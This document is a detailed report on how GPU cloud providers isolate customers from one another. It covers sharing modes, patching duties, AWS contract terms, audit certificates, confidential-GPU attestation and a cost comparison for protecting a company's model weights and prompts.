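Isolation promises have held up best where customers do not share a component. The toolkit flaws and the leaks across MIG or vGPU do not expose a customer to other tenants if that customer has the whole server, as on CoreWeave's Kubernetes nodes or Lambda's Superclusters. The remaining risks are the network and the reuse of the machine. A whole GPU in the customer's own VM also provides strong isolation if the operator partitions NVLink.

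The strongest evidence is against using container isolation to defend against hostile customers. Runpod answers a plain "No" to the question of whether other users can access a customer's data. That is too confident for this type of boundary, even with same-day patching, because a new flaw has appeared in the toolkit in each of the last three years.

AWS's statement that a workload on one MIG instance "cannot affect a workload on another" is false if taken literally. But none of the experiments read a neighbour's memory across MIG instances, so the partition has so far protected the contents of weights and prompts. Google Cloud's more cautious advice, which mentions both side channels and the shared driver, fits the evidence better. Microsoft's "hardware-backed security boundary" for the A10 may well keep one customer out of another's memory, but it does not hide what the other is doing.

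Several promises remain untested in public, including the separation between eighths of an RTX PRO 6000 on Google Cloud, the separation between Alibaba Cloud's serverless slices, and the clearing of GPU memory between serverless customers. Nobody has yet independently measured whether Blackwell isolates MIG instances better, as NVIDIA states.

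## Shared responsibility, contracts and audit reports

Most of the isolation promises described so far come from documentation and launch posts. The provider's shared responsibility model, contract and audit reports determine who must repair a failed isolation boundary and who pays for the damage.

### Who secures what

AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud each publish a document that divides security duties between provider and customer. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers everything from the host's operating system and virtualisation layer down to the building. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which on a rented VM means patching the guest operating system and applications and configuring the firewall.

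The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the type of service. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* makes customers responsible for the operating system on a virtual machine, but Microsoft is responsible for it when customers supply only application code. Customers are responsible for their data, accounts, devices and settings in every type of service. Google Cloud uses the same scheme and places serverless functions close to finished software such as Google Workspace, where Google handles most of the security.

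None of these three texts mentions GPUs, so the following assignment is mostly an inference from the general rule.

| Part | Fractional VM | Kubernetes node with whole GPUs | Serverless container |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA software on the provider's host | Provider | Normally none, with passthrough | Provider |
| GPU driver in the customer's VM | Customer | Usually supplied by the provider, kept current by the customer | The customer manages no VM |
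| Container Toolkit | Customer, if it runs containers | Same as the driver | Provider |
| GPU type and size | Customer | Customer | Customer, from a short list |
| Who else uses the chip | Provider | Customer | Provider |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. AWS tells customers to choose services carefully because their responsibilities vary with the choice, and Microsoft counts configuration choices among the customer's permanent duties. A customer who picks an eighth of an L4 has therefore made a security decision, but AWS's product page for that machine does not mention isolation, and AWS decides who gets the other seven eighths.

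Responsibility is simpler to assign for model endpoints. Microsoft secures the infrastructure and the environment that hosts the model, and customers decide what data to send. Microsoft recommends that companies new to AI start with finished products because these require the least security work and expertise, but they also give the customer the least to inspect.

Google Cloud criticizes the shared responsibility model, writing that it "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes" and that the duties are hard to separate when investigating an incident. Separating those duties would be hard after a theft by a co-tenant, because the evidence would be on a host that the victim cannot examine.

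### Who patches a flaw in the GPU driver?

NVIDIA announces fixes for flaws in its vGPU software and its ordinary display drivers in the same bulletins, so one bulletin may concern customers of very different products.

A fractional VM depends on two pieces of NVIDIA software, the guest driver and the Virtual GPU Manager. The guest driver runs inside the VM, and the customer has to update it. AWS, for example, makes EC2 customers responsible for the guest operating system and the software on it, including security patches. The Virtual GPU Manager, which keeps tenants apart, runs on the host, where only the provider can update it.

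Microsoft's notices about Azure's A10 machines give an idea of what customers are told. In the spring of 2024, Microsoft emailed customers that it would soon move to version 17 of the vGPU software, which was backward compatible only with version 16. Customers had until 31 May to update their guest drivers. Microsoft set another deadline, 15 June 2026, for the move to version 20, according to *Customer Advisory*, a notice from the cloud desktop vendor Workspot. Customers whose VMs still ran version 17 had to upgrade. In April 2026, Microsoft offered version 18 for these VMs but did not yet support version 20 in them.

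Microsoft issued both notices to avoid breaking VMs when it changed the hosts. They identify the main version but not the exact release, which a customer would need to tell whether the host has a particular fix. The customer can't work this out from the guest driver's version either, because host and guest can run different main versions.

AWS's contract offers little more. In its Service Terms, last updated on 11 May 2026, AWS agrees to make reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance in advance, except in emergencies. An urgent security patch could easily fall under that exception, and the clause does not oblige AWS to confirm afterwards that it has finished. AWS can also update its Nitro hypervisor and the firmware of its Nitro cards without interrupting customers, which should make patching faster but gives customers no sign that an update has happened. AWS does not specify there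 whether it can update the vGPU software behind G6f in the same way.

On a Kubernetes node with whole GPUs, the driver usually runs inside the customer's own VM, so the customer often has to install the fixes that the provider prepares. According to AWS's *Best Practices for Security*, AWS keeps its standard machine image for EKS up to date, but customers who use managed node groups must move their running nodes to the new image themselves to get the fixes. With EKS Auto Mode, AWS takes over the patching and replaces every node within 21 days.

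Google Cloud provides operating system patches for GKE nodes and installs them automatically if the customer has left automatic upgrades on. A customer who has postponed upgrades, for example through a maintenance policy, has to upgrade manually. Google Cloud's list of responsibilities does not include GPU drivers. On GKE Standard, responsibility for the driver depends on how the customer chose to manage it. According to NVIDIA, either Google's installer or NVIDIA's GPU Operator can do this.

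Microsoft is the most explicit about GPUs. It writes that new AKS node images contain current GPU drivers and address vulnerabilities that the GPU manufacturers have identified. The customer still has to upgrade the nodes, automatically or by hand. Microsoft does not maintain the driver if the customer skipped the standard driver installation.

A Kubernetes customer who does this work can check the result. Microsoft's guide shows how to read the driver version on each group of nodes with NVIDIA's command-line tool, and the customer can compare it with the version in NVIDIA's bulletin. Nodes with a fractional GPU are again an exception, because they also depend on software on the provider's host.

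**A serverless container** leaves the customer nothing to patch. AWS says it secures the underlying machine for Fargate, its service for running Pods without managing nodes. The same should hold for Cloud Run and Azure Container Apps, since Google and Microsoft install the GPU driver there. Neither company publishes the exact driver version, however, so it is less clear how a customer would learn that a flaw had been fixed. Modal's promise to fix critical flaws within 24 hours is more useful because it sets a deadline, but a customer cannot easily confirm that Modal met it on every host.

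People can be unsure which of these cases they are in. In *Are NVIDIA driver updates needed on AKS or ML VMs*, Savory (2024), whose only A10 machines were in an AKS cluster or behind a machine learning endpoint, asked Microsoft about the A10 email. A Microsoft employee replied that the service takes care of managed endpoints, but the user has to maintain the AKS nodes.

### What AWS puts in its contract

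Section 96 of the AWS Service Terms makes one isolation promise contractual. It states that AWS personnel do not have access to customers' content on Nitro machines and that "no technical means or APIs" exist for them to read, copy or modify it. AWS also commits to log all access to the interfaces its staff use to operate the system. This is unusually firm for a cloud contract, because it covers what staff are able to do, while most privacy terms only restrict what they may do.

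The promise covers AWS's own staff. Neither section 96 nor the section on EC2 contains a promise about other customers. The difference is easy to overlook in AWS's guide for customers who run SAP's business software, which puts two assurances next to each other in one list. AWS refers to the Service Terms for the assurance that staff cannot reach customer content, and to its white paper for the assurance that customers never share processor cores or memory pages.

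AWS's marketing also goes further than its contract on GPUs. AWS advertises that no operator can access data that customers send to a GPU, while Section 96 covers content "on" a Nitro machine and doesn't mention GPUs. The section very likely covers the memory of a GPU that belongs entirely to one VM. On G6f, software on the host most likely manages the chip for several customers, so the promise would depend on how AWS built that software. AWS may well have built it so that its staff have no access, but no outside review has confirmed this, since Redford and Kuan's review of Nitro for NCC Group predates G6f.

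The general terms are much weaker. In the Customer Agreement of 1 June 2026, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content", but it provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that content will be secure. Section 96 of the Service Terms probably survives this disclaimer, because the Service Terms take precedence where the two documents conflict. Statements in AWS's documentation are harder to rely on, because the agreement also replaces any earlier "representations" between AWS and the customer. A customer who relied on AWS's statement that a workload on one MIG instance cannot affect another would have to overcome both the disclaimer and the replacement clause.

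Even a customer who proved a breach would recover little. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and the value of the customer's content, and it caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. A company that rented one of AWS's $193-a-month desktops with a fractional GPU for a year would have paid $2,316. If a neighbour stole model weights worth millions from that desktop, AWS would owe at most that amount. If the neighbour only crashed the GPU, the usual remedy would be a credit for the time the service was unavailable, provided the outage met AWS's definition.

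For accounts in the European Union that contract with AWS's Luxembourg company, the caps do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Leaving a known, critical flaw on a shared host for many months might qualify, though a customer would first need to find out that it had happened. Google Cloud offers its customers a different way to cover the gap, through a cyber insurance programme with Munich Re and Allianz that it still labels a preview.

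The agreement addresses a hostile customer mainly by letting AWS suspend an account that could harm other customers' systems or content, but AWS does not promise to do so. Customers who let their own users share a GPU are responsible for what those users do and must cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about that use. If one user of a shared EKS node stole another's model, the victim's claim would be against the AWS customer who put them on the node.

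### Limits on encryption, testing and previews

The agreement makes customers responsible for protecting their own content, which "might include use of encryption". Encrypting stored weights is worthwhile, but as on a marketplace machine, the protection ends once the program decrypts them for use.

AWS's terms leave it unclear how far customers may test the isolation boundary. Customers may run and publish benchmarks and comparative tests if they disclose everything needed to repeat them, but they may not reverse engineer AWS's services. Timing one's own memory accesses on a G6f machine might count as a benchmark, while using the results to work out how AWS divides the chip might count as reverse engineering. The agreement also restricts what customers may publish about their use of AWS. This uncertainty may be one reason researchers have studied partitioned GPUs mostly on their own machines,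 although the risk of harming other tenants is a sufficient reason by itself.

Features in preview deserve particular caution. Unless AWS has told the customer otherwise, its previews are only for evaluation, and customers should not process sensitive data on them. Any information AWS discloses about a preview is also confidential. Microsoft offers AKS previews "as is", outside its service-level agreements and limited warranty. One of them is the managed GPU node pool, in which AKS installs the driver and related software. This would relieve customers of most of the GPU maintenance, but Microsoft advises against using it in production.

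AWS can change the agreement with immediate effect by posting a new version. It gives 12 months' notice before it ends a material function that a customer uses. A switch from one GPU sharing mode to another would probably not trigger that notice if AWS never disclosed the first mode.

### What auditors and certificates attest

Specialist clouds often answer questions about isolation with audit reports. Runpod has a fairly complete set, including SOC 2 Type II and SOC 3 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate. It also signs agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and provides a letter about NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

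SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body. Its criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own system and controls, and the auditor tests them against the criteria. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether suitable controls existed on a given date, and for a Type II report, whether they worked over a period of months.

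The criteria set general aims, such as limiting access to data, and let the company decide how to meet them. A provider could therefore obtain a good report with MIG, time-slicing or plain containers, as long as it operated its controls as described. The report might well name the sharing mode if the company included it in its description, but the criteria don't require that. The public may not be able to look it up. Runpod, for example, requires customers to request access to some of its documents. A Type II report covers past months, so it may not include a recently launched GPU product.

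An ISO 27001 certificate is about how a company manages security, including whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and follows up. Runpod says its certificate, which the auditing firm Sensiba issued for August 2026 to August 2029, "covers the management system, not individual products or services". Runpod relies on partners' data centres, so its certificate does not automatically extend to the building where the GPU is.

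A HIPAA agreement, formally a business associate agreement, is a contract in which the provider accepts duties towards protected health information, not an audit. The protection can also depend on which features the customer uses. Modal, for example, advises keeping health information out of memory snapshots. Runpod's NIS2 letter is a statement by its management. Runpod points out that NIS2 is a directive about managing risks and reporting incidents, and that no certificate for it exists.

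Runpod's marketing is less precise than its compliance page. In a guide to its SOC 2 report, Runpod lists isolated containers among the things the report covers and calls each environment "sandboxed". A reader could conclude that an auditor had approved the boundary between customers. The audit may have tested how Runpod configures and monitors its containers, but it does not make them a stronger barrier against flaws like those in the toolkit. Runpod concedes in the same guide that its certifications are a precondition for the customer's own compliance and cannot replace it.

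Customers can also use their provider's audit reports in their own audits. Google Cloud tells customers that they can present its default encryption and infrastructure controls to their auditors as evidence, and AWS describes controls that customers "fully inherit". This saves much duplicate work, but a small company may pass an audit partly because of its provider's report without anyone asking whether other customers share its GPU.

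### Should providers disclose the sharing mode?

There is a reasonable case for keeping current disclosure practices. Few customers could judge whether a vGPU scheduler is safe, but a qualified reviewer with access to the design can. NCC Group's review of Nitro is a good example, since no customer could have established from outside that AWS staff have no way in. Publishing details might also help attackers, who could look for hosts with an old driver or work out how to land on the same chip as a chosen victim. A provider that has published its sharing mode is also less free to change it. Google Cloud, citing a Cloud Security Alliance report, writes that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration, so customers may gain more from safe default settings than from more documentation.

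The argument that disclosure would help attackers is convincing for how a provider assigns customers to chips, but weak for the sharing mode. Chip assignment should probably stay secret, because an attacker on a shared GPU first has to be placed on the same chip as the victim. But NVIDIA's public lists are enough to infer that AWS time-slices the L4, and an attacker can rent a slice and experiment on it. Keeping the sharing mode secret mostly disadvantages customers who don't have time to do this.

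Providers already publish comparable facts elsewhere. AWS explains which processor caches its customers share. Google Cloud discloses that each VM running a GKE control plane, the software that manages a cluster, serves only one customer. It also warns GKE customers about the risks of time-slicing. These disclosures don't seem to have made either company's services noticeably less safe, and they let customers choose a suitable product.

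Driver versions are harder to disclose safely because attackers can use an exact version number to work out which flaws are still open. Alibaba Cloud nevertheless publishes the version for its serverless GPUs. A provider reluctant to do so could commit to a patching deadline, as Modal does, and have an auditor confirm that it meets the deadline. This would give customers most of what they need without revealing which hosts are vulnerable.

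Audits and disclosure also depend on each other, which weakens the case for the present arrangement. NCC Group could examine AWS's claims about operator access because AWS had written them down in specific terms. AWS has published no similarly specific claim about the separation between two customers on one L4, so an auditor would first have to ask AWS what it promises.

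## What a customer can check

A customer can run checks inside the rented machine to answer some of the questions that providers leave open. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi command, which comes with the driver, prints the GPU's name, memory and identifiers, and ordinary system commands describe the processor and the kernel. These checks take a few minutes. Attestation takes more work and needs a particular kind of machine, but it gives much stronger evidence.

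### Readings from inside the machine

The product name is usually the most informative detail a customer can check on a fractional VM. It gives the chip and the memory, as in Azure's A10-4Q, so a quarter of an L4 should appear as an L4-6Q and an eighth as an L4-3Q.

Google Cloud's documentation leaves open how VMs share an RTX PRO 6000, but the type name could show this, because MIG-backed types have an extra number. DC-2-48Q would be a two-slice MIG instance with all of its memory, which leaves no room for a second VM. DC-2-24Q would have half the memory of such an instance, so another VM could take turns on it. DC-48Q, without the extra number, would mean time-slicing on the undivided chip.

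| Reading | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Product name such as L4-6Q | A vGPU with 6 GB | Who has the other three quarters |
| Virtualization mode "Pass-Through" | The VM has the physical GPU | Whether several containers in that VM share it |
| Virtualization mode "VGPU" | Software on the host manages the GPU | The version of that software |
| An identifier that begins with "MIG-" | A hardware partition | Whether other programs use the same partition |
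| Total memory well below the chip's | A slice of some kind | Which kind |
| Kernel log that mentions gVisor | A gVisor sandbox | Whether a virtual machine surrounds it |

The command nvidia-smi -q shows the virtualization mode, which is normally "None" on a bare-metal server. The command nvidia-smi -L shows any MIG partition on the line below its GPU, such as 2g.10gb below an A100 in an AWS example.

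Plain time-slicing is the hardest mode to spot because the GPU looks whole. One clue is memory use, which covers the whole chip on a GPU shared this way. If several gigabytes are in use before the customer has started anything, another program is probably using the GPU. The monitoring tool may still list no other processes, because a container normally can't see processes outside itself. Low memory use proves little, since another program may not have started yet.

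gVisor is easier to recognise. Its kernel log, which the dmesg command prints, normally begins with a line about starting gVisor instead of the usual hardware messages. A Modal customer could use this to find out which of the two sandboxes in Modal's description surrounds a particular container.

Customers on a chip with GDDR6 memory, such as the A10 or L4, should also check whether error-correcting code is on. It no longer stops every Rowhammer attack, but attacks are far easier without it.

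All of these readings come from the host. The host's vGPU software reports the vGPU type to the VM, and the host operator supplies the driver files that a container uses. A large cloud has little reason to falsify the readings, so on AWS or Azure they are a good way to catch a misunderstanding, such as a "whole" GPU that is actually a slice. They are much weaker evidence on a marketplace machine, where the owner can change the files and could profit from passing off a cheaper card.

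Even accurate readings from the host describe only the customer's own share. They do not identify the co-tenants or show whether anyone cleared the memory beforehand. A customer could search newly allocated GPU memory for leftover data, but finding none would not show that caches and registers were clear, and finding some would give the customer someone else's data. It is better to ask the provider whether it clears memory between customers.

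AWS states that customers can see the true layout of the processor's caches from inside a VM, so they can work out whether they share the last-level cache with another VM. On a typical server with two Intel processors, a VM half the size of the largest one does not share it. AWS offers no comparable way to find out what a G6f customer shares inside the GPU.

A customer of a model endpoint cannot inspect the machine, but it can use two of its own accounts to test whether accounts share a prompt cache. It sends a long, unusual prompt from one account, repeats it from the other and reads the number of cached tokens in the second response. Any number above zero would show that the two accounts share a cache. A zero is weaker evidence, because the second request may have reached a different server, so the customer should repeat the test many times.

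### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the host's word with a signature from the hardware. On a machine with a confidential GPU, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The customer creates a VM with the confidential option on. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read, and records a fingerprint of the software that the VM started with.
2. The driver inside the VM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. Data on its way to the GPU waits in encrypted form in a staging area that NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.
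3. Whoever wants proof sends the VM a fresh random number. The processor returns a report that contains the number, the fingerprint and its own firmware version, and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number rules out an old report.
4. The GPU signs a second report about its firmware and its confidential mode.
5. A verifier checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the contents with the values it expects.
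6. A key service sends the VM the key to the encrypted weights only if the check succeeds. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted session.

The two reports come from different chips, so they have to be linked. A common method is for software in the VM to check the GPU's report. The processor's fingerprint covers that software, so a remote party who recognises the fingerprint knows that the VM would have refused a GPU that failed the check.

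These protections can fail if the key service releases the key to any genuine confidential VM, because an attacker can rent one and request the key. The key policy has to specify the fingerprint of the customer's own software. The customer must therefore build that software reproducibly and update the policy with every release.

The customer also chooses who verifies the machines. Microsoft runs its own service, Azure Attestation, and can set its Managed HSM (a hardware vault for keys) to release a key only after the check. A customer who distrusts the cloud provider may not want it to verify its own machines. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Google's Confidential Space, an environment for running a container on data that its operator cannot see, can use Intel's verifier instead. Customers can also run the checks themselves, for example with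 NVIDIA's Local GPU Verifier.

The firmware version in the report matters because a verifier that accepts outdated firmware would approve a machine with a known vulnerability. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record two vulnerabilities in the firmware of Intel's version of confidential computing, TDX, in February and August 2026, and one affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April. But strict checks can disrupt a service, because a failed check keeps it from starting. In October 2025, a firmware update at Google changed the format of AMD's reports in a way that could break customers' verification software. For a time that year, two new Linux releases did not support remote attestation.

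Attestation covers one machine, but a prompt usually passes through several. Microsoft points out that gateways, logs, traces and caches can sit outside the protected area, and that attesting the GPU does not establish how they handle a request. Lugani and Narjala describe open-source tools from Google that address this by encrypting a prompt on the user's device so that only the attested model server can decrypt it. If a company attests its GPU but decrypts user traffic at an ordinary load balancer, its model weights are much better protected than its users' prompts.

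### Where confidential GPUs are for sale

| Offer | GPU | Processor technology | Price per hour on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud G4 | One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | AMD SEV | $4.50 plus surcharge |
| Google Cloud A3 High | One H100, 80 GB | Intel TDX | $10.92 plus about $1.10 |
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | One H100, 94 GB | AMD SEV-SNP | From $6.98 |
| Verda | One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | AMD SEV-SNP | $2.78 |
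| Verda | Eight B200s or B300s | AMD SEV-SNP | $9.32 or $11.92 per GPU |

The smallest size in each of these offers has a whole GPU. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists g4-standard-48, which has one full RTX PRO 6000, and none of the fractional sizes. Microsoft's *GPU options* lists one confidential GPU family on Azure, and *NCCads H100 v5 series* lists one size in that family. Microsoft says it will add machines with several confidential GPUs.

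Serverless customers have no direct equivalent either. Azure's serverless GPUs do not support confidential computing, and Google Cloud promises it for VMs and GKE nodes but has not announced it for GPUs on Cloud Run. Google's Confidential Space comes closest, since the customer supplies a container, and it has supported H100s since June 2026. A shared service would probably be difficult to offer with NVIDIA's design for confidential containers. NVIDIA's *Supported platforms* requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same VM, so a provider could not give the eight GPUs of one server to eight customers.

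Google's two offers differ in how customers can buy them, which a price comparison doesn't show. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists only spot and "flex-start" purchases for the H100. Google can reclaim a spot machine at short notice, and a flex-start machine runs for at most seven days, so neither suits a model that must be available around the clock. The G4 is also available on demand and with reservations. Both offers require a new VM, because Google cannot convert an existing one. The customer then has to install a recent driver, adjust the Linux settings that protect the connection to the GPU, and reboot.

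The G4's processor protection is weaker, though. It uses SEV, which encrypts the VM's memory but lacks the protection that SEV-SNP adds against a hypervisor that tampers with memory. Google describes operating systems for SEV-SNP and TDX as supporting "isolation and attestation", but says only that those for SEV support SEV. Vertebrae, a Google customer that Lugani and Narjala quote, says it needs hardware-signed attestation of both chips and chose the G4. Before relying on such attestation, a buyer should ask Google which hardware signs the processor's report on a G4.

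Verda, a European GPU cloud, sells the cheapest of these machines. In *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*, it promises separate reports signed through AMD and NVIDIA, which customers can check with standard tools. It also lists the hypervisor, the host's operating system, other customers' VMs and its own management software as untrusted. A small provider has good reason to sell this, because a customer who can verify the machine needs to know less about the company. Confidential GPUs would address the problem of dishonest host owners on marketplaces in the same way.

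According to AWS (2025), customers have been able since September 2025 to verify that an EC2 machine, including one with GPUs, runs only the software they expect. The customer builds a special machine image, and NitroTPM, a security component of AWS's Nitro system, produces a signed document describing what the machine booted. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk on the feature, AWS's key service can check this document before it releases a key. AWS describes the feature as proof of software, drivers and boot processes, and mentions no report signed by the GPU. The customer therefore relies on AWS's own hardware and its contractual promise about operator access, whereas Azure and Verda customers can check signatures from AMD and NVIDIA. AWS does not specify whether the feature covers the fractional G6f sizes.

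### Ways to remove co-tenants

Attestation mainly protects against the people and software that run the host. A customer who is mostly worried about other customers can instead pay to keep them off the same hardware.

| Choice | Who is gone | What customers still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU in a VM | Anyone on the same chip | The host's processor and memory, the hypervisor, possibly NVLink |
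| VM with all of a server's GPUs | Anyone on the same GPUs or NVLink | The network, storage and the provider's own software on the host |
| Dedicated host | Other customers' VMs on the server | The network, storage, and the server itself over time |
| Bare metal | Other customers and the hypervisor | The network, storage, and firmware that an earlier customer may have reached |

A whole GPU can cost less than a slice of a larger one. In April 2026, Holori's *GCP g2-standard-4 Price* listed a Google Cloud machine with a whole L4 at $0.71 an hour. Half of an RTX PRO 6000 costs $2.25 an hour. The L4 is much slower and has half the memory of that slice, but it may be enough for a small model.

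The hypervisor still separates a whole-GPU VM from other customers' VMs, and on the large clouds it is a strong boundary. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides, presents the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps VMs apart. AWS has a 330,000-line machine-checked proof that the engine allows no unauthorised flow of information between VMs. This is the most rigorous statement about co-tenants from any provider of GPUs. A customer with a whole GPU can rely on it more fully than a G6f customer can, because it concerns VMs and the slides don't mention a GPU that several VMs share.

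On AWS, customers can also avoid sharing a server with other customers. Dedicated Instances run on hardware that no other customer uses at that time. Dedicated Hosts also give the customer a particular server and control over what runs on it. AWS News Feed's *Announcing Amazon EC2 G7e instances accelerated by NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* (2026) lists both options for the G7e, AWS's machine with the RTX PRO 6000. AWS promises a single customer "at any given time", which does not cover previous users of the server.

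Google Cloud's equivalent is the sole-tenant node, which its *Virtual machines pricing* mentions for L4 machines. VMs with Intel TDX cannot run on sole-tenant nodes, so a customer who wants Google's confidential H100 must accept that others may use the same server and rely on encryption to protect its data from them.

Bare metal can be inexpensive per GPU, but the customer has to rent the whole server. In *New GPU instance*, the bare-metal provider Latitude.sh advertises a server with eight RTX PRO 6000s from $1.97 per GPU-hour, or almost $16 an hour for the machine.

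### Questions to put in writing

A customer should ask the remaining questions by email or in a contract negotiation. Support staff can answer them in a few sentences if the provider has thought about them, and a written answer is easier to rely on later than a documentation page that may change. The answer binds the provider only if it is in the contract.

| Question | What a good answer looks like |
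|---|---|
| Can another customer use the same physical GPU while my work runs? | "No", or the name of the mode. If the mode is MIG, the answer also says whether an instance can hold more than one customer. |
| Can other customers run on the same host, and what separates us? | Names a hypervisor or sandbox for this product. "Isolated containers" means a plain container until the provider says otherwise. |
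| Where does the GPU driver run, and how quickly do you patch it? | "In your VM", or a deadline in days for the driver, the Container Toolkit and any vGPU software on the host. |
| What do you clear on a GPU before the next customer gets it? | Lists GPU memory and the smaller on-chip stores, names the method, such as a full reset, and applies it at every handover. |
| Do you partition NVLink and InfiniBand between customers? | "Yes", with the method and the date of the last test. |
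| Can your staff, or the owner of the data centre, read my VM's memory? | Explains what makes it technically impossible. A policy that forbids it is a weaker answer. |
| Has an outside tester attacked this product as a hostile co-tenant? | A report that names the product and the boundary. A SOC 2 report rarely does both. |
| Will you tell me before any of these answers change? | A notice period in the contract. |

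A provider may reasonably keep secret where it places customers, but if it won't say whether they share a chip at all, that is a reason to choose another product for valuable weights. The customer can also compare the provider's answers with the readings. If the provider writes that the GPU is dedicated but nvidia-smi reports a vGPU, someone at the provider has misunderstood the product.

### An example: 20 GB of weights and confidential prompts

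Suppose a company has trained a language model with 20 GB of weights and uses it to summarise clients' contracts, so both the weights and the prompts are confidential. The weights don't fit in smaller fractions such as half of an A10 or half of an L4, which have only 12 GB each. A 24 GB slice or a whole L4 would hold them and leave a few gigabytes for the intermediate results the model keeps for each request. A 48 GB half of an RTX PRO 6000 would leave more room for processing several long contracts at once.

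#### A fractional VM

Google Cloud charges $2.25 an hour for half an RTX PRO 6000 in Iowa, according to *Google Compute Engine Machine Type g4-standard-24*, a third-party copy of its price list. The company may also have to pay for the workstation licence, which Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists at $1.10 an hour for a whole RTX PRO 6000, so the total would be between $2.25 and about $3.35 an hour.

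The company could check the vGPU type, the memory and its own driver version. It would have to trust Google to keep the host's vGPU software up to date, clear the memory before and after use, and deny Google staff access. The known side channels mostly reveal activity, but for this company even the length of an answer or the timing of its clients' requests may be sensitive.

#### A serverless container

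On Cloud Run, the company would have a whole GPU while its container ran and pay only for that time. It could confirm the GPU's model and memory from inside the container. It would have to trust Google for the sandbox, any host driver, and the clearing of GPU memory after each shutdown. The clearing matters more here because the weights would often be loaded onto a different chip after an idle period. Each start would also load 20 GB again, so the first client after an idle period would wait.

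Whether this saves money depends on the traffic. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) puts the average on-demand price of an RTX PRO 6000 across nine providers at $3.27 an hour in early November. At that rate, four busy hours a day would cost about $400 a month, compared with almost $2,400 for a GPU running continuously. Serverless providers usually charge more per hour than that, which reduces the number of busy hours a day at which the product still saves money. A company with predictable office hours could get much of the same saving by switching off an ordinary VM at night.

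#### A shared endpoint

Per-token endpoints are built for models that many customers use, but this company's model has only one customer. Running its own weights on dedicated GPUs, as at Together AI or in Microsoft's managed compute, would cost the company roughly as much as a whole GPU and require it to give the provider the weights as a file.

The company could pay per token if it replaced its own model with an open one. It would then have no weights of its own to protect, and its bill would depend on the number of contracts. It could test the cache and read the retention settings, but would otherwise have to trust the provider with its prompts. This option is worth serious consideration if the trained model is only slightly better than the open one, because protecting the trained model may cost more than it is worth.

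#### A confidential whole GPU

With a confidential machine, the company could verify the processor, the GPU and the software before its key service released the weights. It would still have to trust AMD or Intel, NVIDIA, and its own software, since a flaw in the model server exposes prompts even on a confidential machine. It would also have to encrypt prompts all the way to the attested server.

Confidential GPU prices are surprisingly close to those of the slice. Verda charges $2.78 an hour for a confidential RTX PRO 6000. *Google Compute Engine Machine Type g4-standard-48* lists Google's at $4.50, before a confidentiality surcharge that Google waived only during the preview, which ended in August. For a confidential H100, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of about $0.98 an hour, plus small amounts for processor and memory. If the G4 surcharge is similar, the total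 would be around $5.60. On Azure, CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* and *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* show the same $6.98 in the East US 2 region for the confidential and ordinary H100, so Microsoft charges nothing extra there for confidentiality.

| Option | What the company can verify | Whom it must trust with the weights | Cost if it runs all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole L4 in an ordinary VM | Passthrough, memory, driver version | The provider | About $520 |
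| Half an RTX PRO 6000 | vGPU type, memory, own driver version | The provider, including its vGPU software | $1,640 to $2,440 |
| Serverless container, whole GPU | GPU model, perhaps the sandbox | The provider, including its clearing between customers | Depends on use |
| Own weights on a dedicated endpoint | Very little | The provider, which holds the file | Similar to a whole GPU |
| Confidential whole GPU | Signed reports on hardware and software | The chip makers and its own software | $2,030 at Verda, about $4,100 at Google, $5,100 on Azure |

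For this company, the slice is hard to justify because it costs about as much as Verda's confidential machine and still shares the chip with another customer. That leaves the whole L4 or a confidential GPU. If the company trusts a large provider's staff and only wants to keep other customers away from its weights, the L4 is enough, at about $520 a month, provided the model runs fast enough on it. If a client's contract forbids the cloud operator from seeing the documents, only the confidential machine gives the company evidence it can show the client.

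Before it commits, the company should rent the machine for a day, because some accounts cannot start a listed product. In *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with the right quota and machine type could not create a confidential H100 VM because Google had not enabled the feature for the project. The post describes the feature as a preview, so it probably dates from before the general release in July 2025. One day is enough to obtain both signed reports, confirm that the key service rejects a VM with altered software, and measure how long the model takes to load.
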